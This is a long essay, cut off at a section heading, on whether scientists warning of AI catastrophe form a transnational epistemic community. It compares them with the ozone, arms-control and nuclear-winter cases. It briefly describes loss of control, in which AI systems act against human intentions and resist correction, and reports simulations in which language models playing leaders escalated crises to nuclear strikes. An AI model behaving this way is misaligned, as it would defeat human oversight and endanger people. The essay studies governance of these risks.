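# Transnational epistemic communities and the spread of concern about AI catastrophe between states

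## What an epistemic community is and how it is supposed to move governments

An epistemic community is a network of experts, often from several countries, whose shared knowledge shapes what governments want. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) traces the term to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who used it in 1968. Political scientists adopted it in the 1970s and later used it to study how states form the interests they bargain over, in fields including ozone depletion, nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid and banking.

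Scientists who warn about artificial intelligence may qualify as an epistemic community. Since October 2023, senior Chinese and Western researchers have met in closed sessions and signed joint warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale. They think this could happen through loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. It could also happen through misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both worries centre on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The signatories live in states that compete over this technology, and their signatures do not bind any government. It is hard to tell whether officials in Washington, London or Beijing have changed policy because of the warnings, or whether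 the scientists have mostly persuaded one another.

### Haas's definition

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence" in a field, whose views on its policy questions carry authority. The members can come from different professions but have four things in common. The nineteenth-century argument over cholera is a simple illustration.

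Members share values that give them a reason to act. Physicians might hold that saving lives in a port matters more than keeping its trade open. Members also share beliefs about what causes the problem and what would fix it, for example that a microbe causes cholera, where their rivals blamed foul vapours. They share standards of validity, so they agree on what counts as evidence, such as a laboratory culture but not a bad smell near the patient's house. And they share a policy aim, such as common sanitary rules for ships, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off. As Cross recounts, scientists agreed on the cause of cholera only in the late 1890s, and that agreement made the first international sanitary guidelines possible.

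The definition does not require the experts to be right. Haas treats knowledge as "only accepted belief, not correct belief", and he studies the political influence of advice rather than its accuracy. *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler's (1992) study of nuclear arms control, describes American experts whose models of nuclear war shaped leaders' expectations although no such war had taken place. Researchers therefore don't need to settle how likely an AI catastrophe is before asking whether scientists' warnings about it influenced governments.

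Haas separates epistemic communities from neighbouring groups by asking what the members have in common.

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Academic discipline or profession | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legislature or government agency | No | No | No | No |

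An epistemic community differs from an interest group most clearly in how it responds to contrary evidence. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermine their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on. In the international dispute over whaling, he distinguishes the cetologists, who studied whales, from the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied on it. Social movements differ from epistemic communities in what motivates them. Cross gives the example of "Free Tibet" activists, who act on moral conviction rather than professional expertise, though they may well take advice from lawyers who have such expertise.

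Economists as a whole are not an epistemic community, because they share methods and a body of knowledge but no programme. A subgroup such as the Keynesians can also share a programme. By the same reasoning, computer scientists as a whole are not an epistemic community, though some of them form one. Government agencies differ from epistemic communities because they work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. A member of an epistemic community may hold a post in an agency and use its leverage, but Haas expects that person's advice to follow the community's beliefs even when other advice would please superiors or help their career.

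Researchers seldom apply all of this. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's essay and concluded that few of them identified a community by its four shared beliefs. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice. By that standard, the famous signatories of any open letter would qualify, and the theory would predict very little. The strict definition is also hard to apply, because real communities can be divided. Adler concluded that the arms controllers were several factions with common ground against shared rivals.

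### From uncertainty to a lasting view

Haas's causal chain starts with officials who are uncertain what to do because their state's success depends heavily on what other states choose, or because actions have consequences that nobody can fully estimate. They need an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from intervening in it, which guesses about a rival's intentions do not provide. For example, an intelligence service may be able to report whether a foreign government plans to sign a treaty, but whether a more capable AI system would resist correction is a question for people who understand how such systems work.

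Haas thinks it often takes a crisis or shock to break officials' habits and make them notice that they need help. He adds that experts sometimes supply the shock themselves, when news coverage of their findings puts pressure on politicians. Officials who turn to experts may want an explanation of causes, a warning about side effects in other fields, a clearer idea of who would win and lose, or help with drafting a policy. A minister may also want technical backing for a decision already taken, or somebody to share the blame if it goes wrong. Haas acknowledges such motives but argues that experts called in for political reasons can still lead officials in a direction they did not intend.

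The next step, interpretation, matters most in the theory. Experts can tell officials what the state's interest is, or describe the problem so that officials work it out for themselves. A government that thinks of AI purely as a race will see any caution as helping its rival. If it comes to believe that loss of control in one country would harm every country, it gains an interest in its rival's safety as well as its own, even though its military and economic position has not changed.

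The last step in Haas's chain is institutionalisation, because interpretations fade unless somebody keeps restating them. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, sit on advisory bodies, write background reports and brief diplomats. Their view can then outlast the crisis that brought them in. Officials in one state may also influence officials in others, so that policies converge.

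Haas writes that the extent to which states follow expert networks still depends on the international distribution of power. He also notes, from John Ikenberry's study of the postwar economic settlement, that experts could reach agreement only in areas away from political conflict. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics whom Cross discusses, grants that experts may dominate technical questions, such as the effects of pollution, but doubts that leaders learn about the basic issues of international politics in this way. The theory therefore has a fair chance of applying to frontier AI if governments regard it as a matter of engineering safety, but Krebs's doubt is a serious one if they regard it as a matter of national power.

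### Four stages, and the conditions for success

The closing essay of the same 1992 journal issue follows ideas over a longer period. In it, Adler and Haas divide the evolution of a policy into innovation, diffusion, selection and persistence (2009 Spanish translation, *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*).

Experts innovate by framing issues. They narrow the range of political dispute, define what states have at stake and set technical standards. The authors give the example of trade in services. A group of experts brought services under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that governed world commerce, by describing banking, telecommunications and similar industries as "trade" rather than as natural or public monopolies. The authors think the outcome would have leaned towards regulation and away from markets if the United Nations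 Conference on Trade and Development or another international organisation had taken up the subject instead.

Diffusion is the spread of a belief or policy from one country to another. Adler and Haas argue that without it, a new idea would stay inside a research group, an international organisation or a single government. Ideas cross borders through conferences, journals and diplomatic contacts. Diplomats distinguish Track One, official talks between governments, from Track Two, unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different countries. Track Two lets people explore ideas that their governments have not endorsed, but for the same reason, any agreement they reach is not binding.

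Selection happens when a political process picks one idea over its competitors and makes it part of the national interest. The English original, *Conclusion* (1992), calls the experts "catalysts" at this stage because politicians do the choosing. It also hypothesizes that the more influence a community gains in its own state, the more likely that state is to use its power on behalf of the community's practices. On this hypothesis, a network concerned with AI could be well known internationally and still achieve little if its members had no influence at home in the few states that build frontier AI.

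Ideas persist through institutions and habit. Adler and Haas compare this to the evolution of birds, whose skeletons, once adapted for flight, limit what their descendants can become. In the services case, the experts became less involved as negotiators moved on to details, but the framework they had helped choose stayed in place. Rejected ideas also stay on record, and a later generation may take them up again.

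Joint warnings and closed meetings are part of the innovation and diffusion stages. Success in these stages does not prove that governments listen, which happens in the later stages of selection and persistence.

Later case studies have added conditions that favour experts, which Cross summarises in a table. Officials are easier to persuade when an issue is new or complex and also politically prominent, and when they are unhappy with existing policy. Experts have more influence if they can reach all the top decision makers, get involved while the terms of the debate are still disputed, and are more united than competing networks. It also helps if they have respected quantitative data, if the subject concerns natural rather than social systems, and if their proposal fits the norms institutions already have. AI is new, complex and prominent, but it fits the conditions on data and natural systems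 less well. There are no data from past AI catastrophes, and the danger depends on the conduct of companies and armies as well as on the behaviour of machines.

### Cross's revisions and the main objections

Cross thought the concept of an epistemic community had been used too narrowly, and her changes to it affect how one would look for influence. She argues that communities vary in strength, and that the more cohesive ones are more persuasive. She would measure cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, which professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. Her evidence comes partly from committees of the European Union. When their governments give them firm instructions that go against an existing consensus, senior military officers on these committees often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions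 out.

She calls the link between cohesion and influence a hypothesis, and it needs to be applied carefully when the experts are outsiders. Those officers already had a formal place in government. Scientists without one could meet every few months, become friends and settle on a common vocabulary. All of this would count as cohesion, but it would be just as consistent with a network that had influenced only its own members.

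Cross also disputes the emphasis on crises. She argues that uncertainty is nearly constant in international politics, so communities are always at work and may shift policy gradually. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who expects influence at all times has no period without it for comparison. She also includes communities that form inside government or at its invitation, as long as they come to act independently. Such groups have easy access to decision makers, but this makes it difficult to tell who is influencing whom.

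The critics she answers raise problems that her replies do not fully resolve. Krebs suspects that experts' views may reflect their own careers, national cultures or strategic interests. David Toke thinks governments may know more than experts do about how to manage a crisis. In the 1992 issue itself, James Sebenius argued that experts win by bargaining and building coalitions, like everyone else in politics. If he is right, experts may win more because they have strong allies than because their knowledge persuades governments.

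Experts can also push governments apart. Dunlop studied growth hormones in farming and found that expert communities in Europe and the United States read the same scientific evidence differently, and that their interpretations served to justify opposite policies. Scientific contact between two countries therefore does not guarantee convergence.

### What would count as evidence

Haas calls the methods for showing influence "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher identifies the members of a community, establishes what they believed, follows what they did and looks for effects on decision makers at different times. The researcher then asks which other outcomes were credible and whether something else explains the decision makers' choice. Haas also wants researchers to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the periods before,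 during and after its activity. Political scientists call the core of this work process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case by checking for the evidence that each step should have left. For AI, most of the available evidence is timing, borrowed text and testimony from officials.

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If scientists issue a warning in March and a government adopts a matching policy in June, the order of events is consistent with influence. But the release of a startling new AI system in February could have prompted both. Policies also spread for reasons that have nothing to do with scientists. In *Transnational diffusion*, Fabrizio Gilardi sorts the mechanisms by which policies spread into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. If a government sets up an AI safety body because its rivals have one, the dates can look much the same as if experts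 had convinced it. Timing is therefore more useful for ruling out influence, when the policy came before the warning, than for establishing it.

Borrowed text is stronger evidence of influence, because an official document is unlikely to repeat a distinctive phrase or an unusual proposal from an earlier expert statement by coincidence. Stock phrases such as "safe and trustworthy" are too widely used to show influence. Even distinctive wording can pass from officials to experts, because experts who want a hearing learn to write the way officials do. Dunlop warns that a community may refine its position to gain access to decision makers, and that a study which begins only when the experts enter politics will miss this. Researchers can address this by establishing what the experts believed before they had dealings with the government, as Adler and Haas report that the contributors to the 1992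 issue took care to do. Borrowed text also doesn't show that policy has changed, since a ministry can copy a sentence about loss of control into a communiqué and leave its budget, laws and military plans as they were.

Testimony is the most direct evidence of the mechanism, since the theory is about what officials think. Officials sometimes explain in interviews, memoirs or hearings who changed their minds. But they also have reasons to give experts too much credit, because scientific advice makes a decision look legitimate and spreads the blame, which Haas listed as reasons for consulting experts. Experts like to believe that they mattered, and some people close to the AI debate know the theory and admire it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, recommends Adler's article under the title *The emergence of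 cooperation* and likens his arms controllers to the movement's own members. People who set out to follow that example may later describe their work in the same terms, whatever actually happened. Testimony is most credible when it comes from an official who had resisted the experts or had nothing to gain by crediting them, and when documents from the time support it.

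## What ozone and arms-control scientists achieved

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the standard example of scientists changing what governments want. The nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer match for AI because the two governments were military rivals. The 1980s warning that a nuclear war would cause a "nuclear winter" is closer still, because scientists were asking leaders to fear a catastrophe that had never happened. Scientists had the most success with ozone, though even there they had more help than people usually acknowledge.

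### From a hypothesis to a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. They are stable and non-toxic, and for decades nobody suspected them of doing harm. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), US Senate testimony by Richard Benedick, the chief American ozone negotiator, describes how that changed. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan were studying emissions from NASA rockets. They worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades, but they thought the stratosphere contained very little chlorine. The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California at Irvine found that CFCs were a large source of it. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until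 radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes cancer would reach the ground.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. In June 1975 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in a full-page newspaper advertisement to stop making them if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health. It then argued for years that no such evidence existed, as Grundmann recounts in *The role of expertise in governance processes*. American consumers acted sooner. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, gave up CFC sprays in 1975, and other firms followed. In 1977 Congress decided that regulators needed only a reasonable expectation of harm to act, and the government later banned most CFC sprays. European governments let their own producers continue. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in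 *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, estimate that American manufacturers lost about a fifth of the world market as a result.

Concern then faded. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer, but its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

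Atmospheric scientists inside government agencies kept attention on ozone depletion. In 1984 NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration launched an international assessment with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization and several other bodies. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes. UNEP was also running treaty talks, which led to the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

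Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling each spring to about 40 percent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted this. American and Japanese satellites had missed it because their software rejected such low readings as errors. Scientists disagreed for the next two years about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible, but the public was already worried about a "hole" in the sky.

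DuPont changed its position in 1986. That June two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, tested the effects of rising CFC production, using models and assumptions similar to those in the international assessment. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not grow further. In September the industry's trade association endorsed international limits, and DuPont followed. Formal negotiations on a protocol opened three months later.

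The European Community led the opposition. Benedick recalls finding an official instruction to its negotiators on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Some American officials also tried to weaken the treaty, arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed this argument, and President Reagan backed his negotiators. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

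The decisive evidence came after the signing. Measurements from flights over Antarctica linked the ozone hole to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by 1.7 to 3 percent over the year and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, and in 1990 governments agreed in London to end production by 2000.

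### How much of this was the scientists' doing

Haas studied the case himself in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), drawing on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Kenya. He credits an epistemic community with affecting the timing and strictness of the controls. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to "the capture of various decision-making channels". Haas considers their influence on the United States and DuPont the most important, because the actions of those two changed the situation other governments and firms faced.

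The claim depends partly on who counts as a member. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people Haas had in mind, includes Molina, Rowland, Stolarski, Cicerone and Robert Watson of NASA, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If Benedick, the chief negotiator, belongs to the community, then it influenced the American negotiating position almost by definition. His description of the scientists' role as indispensable is also weaker evidence than it would be from an outsider.

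Karen Litfin made the best-known objection in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She agrees that scientists helped to raise the issue, but found that many were reluctant to say what governments should do. Once they had published their findings, knowledge became "something of a collective good" that anybody could use. Influence then passed to what she calls knowledge brokers, who stood between scientists and policymakers and chose how to present the science. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, which reviews the debate, treats this as a challenge to Haas's causal logic, because the interpretation of the facts mattered more than the facts. *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), India Environment Portal's review of Litfin's book, highlights a related point, that experts' power to persuade did not come from their position in institutions.

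The models left plenty of room for interpretation because they covered a hundred years and were very sensitive to their users' assumptions. Haas notes that assuming CFC emissions would grow by 2.5 percent a year, instead of 1.2 percent, raised the projected health effects by 90 percent. Cicerone explained at a congressional hearing that an error factor of two could mean the problem was half or twice as big as predicted. Industry saw this uncertainty as a reason to wait, though its critics thought it justified action. In 1986, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Focusing on chlorine let them argue for deep cuts without first settling how much ozone would be lost.

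The ozone hole also fits Litfin's account better than Haas's. Benedick says most scientists regarded it as an anomaly during the negotiations, and it was not officially on the agenda in Montreal. Grundmann concludes that it still influenced the talks, and Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger. The order of events supports them. Before the hole was reported in May 1985, years of scientific work and diplomacy had produced a convention without limits, and a treaty with limits followed within two and a half years. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, also rejects the textbook story that scientific consensus came first and policy followed.

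Haas and Litfin give too little weight to money, at least in DuPont's case. Maxwell and Briscoe show that CFCs had become a poor business, with too much capacity and prices that had not risen in real terms for a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them, but customers would pay that much only if governments restricted CFCs. Steed also thought that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first, and DuPont preferred a treaty that would bind its European rivals too. The company's managers later insisted that science alone had driven the decision to stop production, but European producers, who had access to the same science and faced no comparable threat of regulation at home, accepted limits late and reluctantly.

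Haas is right about the 1970s. Without Molina and Rowland there would have been no issue, and Rowland then campaigned across the United States for controls. Even James Lovelock, an early opponent of regulation who disliked Rowland's methods, told Grundmann that without them the public and politicians would probably never have taken the problem seriously. Haas is also right about the period after March 1988, when new measurements led to much tighter controls and the European Community agreed to a ban. Litfin's account of the 1987 treaty is more convincing than his, though the distinction between scientists and brokers is less sharp than she suggests. Rowland was both, and Watson and Benedick fit her description of brokers about as well as they fit Haas's list of members.

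### American ideas in Moscow

The arms controllers had no equivalent of an ozone measurement. Adler studied a theory that American physicists, economists and strategists developed in the 1950s and early 1960s about how two enemies would behave in a crisis. Their goal was what they called strategic stability, in which each of two nuclear powers could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gains by striking first. Missile defence threatens this balance because a country that could shoot down most of the retaliation might be tempted to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to be safe. According to the theory, both countries are therefore better off if they leave their cities undefended.

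Many people found this perverse, including some who later argued for it. In the early 1950s a group of mostly MIT physicists had told the US government that it could and should build defences against Soviet bombers. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, was staff director of a secret government study of defence in 1957. He came away convinced that no defensive effort could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was willing to match it. The notes to *The emergence of cooperation* also describe rivals on both sides, with some strategists who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war and a peace movement that wanted to abolish the weapons. Most senior American officers thought the new theories odd.

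Adler credits the community with drawing up a negotiating agenda, thinking through the American bargaining position, proposing methods of verification, suggesting rules for review and withdrawal, and being instrumental in passing these ideas to the Soviet Union. That took a long time. At technical talks in Geneva in 1958, Western delegates often said that they expected to win over their Eastern counterparts by logical argument. In 1967, when President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, Kosygin still maintained that defences were harmless because they saved lives. Yet in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites, which they later reduced to one, with up to a hundred interceptors at each.

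Adler's case is strong on the American side, where members of the community held government posts and helped to write the proposals. It is weaker on the Soviet side, because Soviet leaders could have had several motives for signing the ABM Treaty. *The purposes of arms control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because it served supporters who wanted disarmament, others who wanted stability, and others who wanted an advantage over the rival. A Soviet leader who cared nothing for stability theory could still have signed to hold back an American technology he feared, or to save money. Arms controllers had supplied the treaty's terms, but the Soviet signature does not prove that they had persuaded anyone in Moscow of their ideas.

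### Pugwash and the way in

Scientists from the two blocs met mainly at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. These began in 1957 in the Nova Scotian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called on scientists to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Participants came as individuals and met in private. But the Soviet participants needed their government's permission to travel, and the most senior belonged to the Academy of Sciences and could report to officials when they got home. During the 1960s American participants used Pugwash and smaller bilateral meetings to argue that missile defences would speed up the arms race.

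In 1962, these contacts brought an idea into the official talks on a nuclear test ban, though it did not decide the result. The talks had stalled because the United States wanted to inspect suspicious tremors on Soviet territory, and Moscow regarded inspections as spying. At a Pugwash meeting in London that September, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which could record tremors without foreign inspectors constantly present. The Soviet government took up the idea within months, but the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

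In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista studies such contacts using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides. He concludes that transnational networks were at times crucial in changing Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. The networks gave moderates in a closed society information and ideas to use against hardliners. Evangelista explains their influence by domestic structure, meaning how a state organises power and how much room it leaves for outside voices. The Soviet system was so centralised that foreigners and independent-minded scientists had few ways to influence policy. But if an idea reached the top leader, he could impose it on everyone below him. As the system opened up in its last years, more people got a hearing, but it became harder for any of them to get a policy carried out.

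Access therefore depended on a few individuals. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised Mikhail Gorbachev and knew many American scientists. In 1986, during a Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing, he helped arrange for an American environmental group to place seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. A few years earlier, officials would have called this espionage. The Soviet leadership had since changed, though the scientists were still making much the same arguments.

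Evangelista's evidence has limits. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), notes on an interview with him while he was writing the book, mentions that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Testimony from participants has to fill the gaps. A rival explanation is that Reagan's hard line did most to bring down the Soviet empire, a view that Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, calls conservative mythology. The two explanations are compatible, since American pressure may have convinced Soviet leaders that they needed a new policy, and the networks may have supplied one. Evangelista's more limited claim, that outside ideas favoured moderate responses over hard-line ones, fits this sequence.

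### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and collapse the climate. It grew out of the same science as the ozone warnings. In 1982 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who is also on Haas's list of ozone experts, published *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War* with John Birks. They argued that fires would produce enough smoke to darken the northern hemisphere for weeks.

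Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modeled the climatic effects of nuclear war in *Nuclear Winter* (1983), a paper in the journal *Science*. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, daylight fell to a few percent of normal and inland temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25°C. They also found that a war of only about 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities. The superpowers then held more than a hundred times as much. But their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds, seasons or oceans to soften the cold.

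That same year, the Soviet scientists Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Academy's computing centre in Moscow, used a three-dimensional model of the world's atmosphere and also found drastic cooling over the continents. The agreement impressed many people, but the results were not fully independent, because the Soviet model was a coarse version of an American one, Aleksandrov had spent time at an American research centre, and both teams made similar assumptions about smoke.

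Sagan presented the theory to the public before the paper came out, in a magazine with millions of readers and at a conference in Washington with a live link to scientists in Moscow. He also argued that if there was a threshold beyond which a war would wreck the climate, both sides should cut their arsenals below it. This demand depended on a number that the science could not yet support. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who used a better model, reported in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986) that the oceans would keep the land warmer and that rain would remove much of the smoke. They expected something closer to a nuclear autumn and saw no clear threshold. In 1990 the original team also lowered its estimates of the cooling, though it still thought the climatic effects could kill more people than the bombs.

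In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov used a modern climate model and found that smoke from a full-scale war would rise higher and stay up longer than the early models had suggested. They estimated that the world would cool by an average of 7 or 8 degrees for several years. That estimate still depends heavily on how much smoke the fires would produce, which nobody can test at full scale.

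Historians have found that the nuclear winter theory had little effect on American policy. Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), describes a government that acknowledged the theory and carried on as before. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and for research into missile defence, both of which it already favoured. In an interview that year, Reagan mentioned scientists' warnings that a nuclear war could destroy the earth as we know it. But he already detested nuclear weapons and was committed to missile defence, so the remark doesn't show that the theory changed his mind.

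The evidence of influence is better on the Soviet side, though most of it is testimony. In 2000 Gorbachev told an interviewer that the work of Russian and American modellers had been a great stimulus to act. He had access to it through Velikhov, whose committee of scientists had promoted the research. But he was speaking years later, and he had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including their cost. Soviet officials had also welcomed the theory early on as a way to embarrass Washington. The theory may have strengthened a conviction Gorbachev already held, but no one has shown that a particular Soviet concession depended on it.

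### Conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

These cases suggest four conditions that help scientists change policy across borders. AI partly meets two and does not currently meet the other two.

The first is evidence that opponents can measure for themselves. Governments agreed to halve CFC production while the science was uncertain, but they agreed to end it only after instruments had detected the damage. The evidence for nuclear winter came only from computer models, so every revision of the models weakened the case. AI is somewhere in between. Researchers can test existing systems and record dangerous behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All the models tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.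 Anyone with access to the models can repeat such a test, but it measures behaviour in a simulation, and officials can dispute the argument that the same behaviour would lead to a real catastrophe.

Scientists also do better when the dangerous product has a substitute that its makers want to sell. CFC substitutes were not cheap, but the refrigerant was such a small part of a refrigerator's price that customers hardly noticed. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, observes that ozone depletion was unusually open to a technological solution, which gave companies a central role. Climate scientists lacked this advantage. By 1988 they had framed the problem and proposed policies, and a conference in Toronto called on rich countries to cut their emissions by a fifth by 2005, but governments did not adopt the target. Haas doubted that his model would work for climate, because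 the costs were high and unevenly spread and the United States was reluctant. Frontier AI has no substitute that offers the same economic and military benefits without the risk. A company with strong safety methods would still be selling frontier AI, though it might profit, much as DuPont did, from rules that its rivals would struggle to meet.

Access to leaders matters at least as much as the quality of the argument. The ozone scientists had colleagues in NASA and the State Department, the arms-control scientists advised presidents, and Velikhov could speak to Gorbachev. Some AI scientists have similar access, although it varies between countries and changes with governments. If Evangelista is right, access should also work differently in the two leading AI powers. In China's centralised party-state, scientists should have few routes to the leadership but a large effect if they reach it.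 In the United States, they should get a hearing easily but struggle to turn it into lasting policy, because many other groups get a hearing too.

Finally, each government must be able to check that the others are keeping their promises. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and satellites could photograph the large radars that missile defences needed. Fujimoto and Benz cite a later treaty on medium-range missiles, under which inspectors had to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. They did so by measuring the neutrons from the warheads. No equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to read a system's purposes from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts on all sides would accept. Satellites can photograph the data centres where companies train frontier AI, but the images cannot show what the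 chips inside are computing.

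## Whether scientists who warn of AI catastrophe form an epistemic community

It is less clear that a community exists for AI than for ozone, where Haas could list the experts and the argument was about who belonged on the list. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, finds members in many countries and professions, but thinks nobody can precisely define the group, because only shared concerns hold it together. Haas's definition requires more than shared concerns, since members must also share values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim.

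*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied his theory to AI researchers and engineers in general. It credited them with access to top decision makers but noted doubts about whether they were coherent enough on military AI to match the experts behind the ABM Treaty. That group is too broad, since AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their work is. A better candidate is the research field called AI safety, which developed mainly in the United States and Britain, together with the senior Chinese and Western scientists who sign warnings. Many of the signatories came from outside that field. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known Western signatories, were famous for their work on neural networks long before they joined the debate about AI catastrophe.

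### Values and policy aims

The fullest study of the field's values is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues. They trace those values to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which makes protecting the distant future a moral priority; and the study of existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a similar history, starting with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

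Ahmed and her colleagues examined four sites where the field recruits people and produces knowledge: online community-building, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Online community-building includes debate on web forums and advisers who steer students towards careers in AI safety. They infer that the four activities reinforce one another. For example, a student may come across the field's ideas in a reading group, take a job because of them, and then use research from the same forums at work. In their view, this has merged several overlapping groups into a single epistemic community. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so they can keep bringing its ideas into the global debate.

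This use of the term is looser than Haas's because it requires shared values and methods of producing knowledge, but not a common policy or agreement on causes. The study is good evidence on values and on how closed the field can be. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's finding that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and warns of a monoculture that outsiders cannot easily challenge.

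The Chinese scientists came to the subject differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates Chinese concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent figures, gives an earlier example. In 2015 Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that machines might surpass the human brain. He hoped that humanity would merge into this "superbrain", though he admitted it might turn out to be a devil rather than an angel. The Western field has some similar roots. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces its culture partly to transhumanism, a movement that wants to overcome human limits through technology.

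Both groups want humanity to survive and keep control of its machines. Almost everyone shares this goal, so it does little to distinguish a community. The physicians in the cholera example stood out because they put lives ahead of trade. The scientists differ on whether to make the equivalent trade-off, which would be giving up some progress in AI for safety.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is among the most cautious. He signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence. He was still arguing for safety first in a February 2026 China Daily interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026). Huang also signed the letter, but said in 2025 that people should speed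 up defences rather than slow AI down. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the line that equal progress would make on a graph.

In joint statements, members have agreed on more spending on safety research, tests before release, and red lines that no AI system should cross. This is a real policy aim, but it leaves open whether anyone should slow down, which would place the greatest burden on companies and governments.

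### Beliefs about the cause

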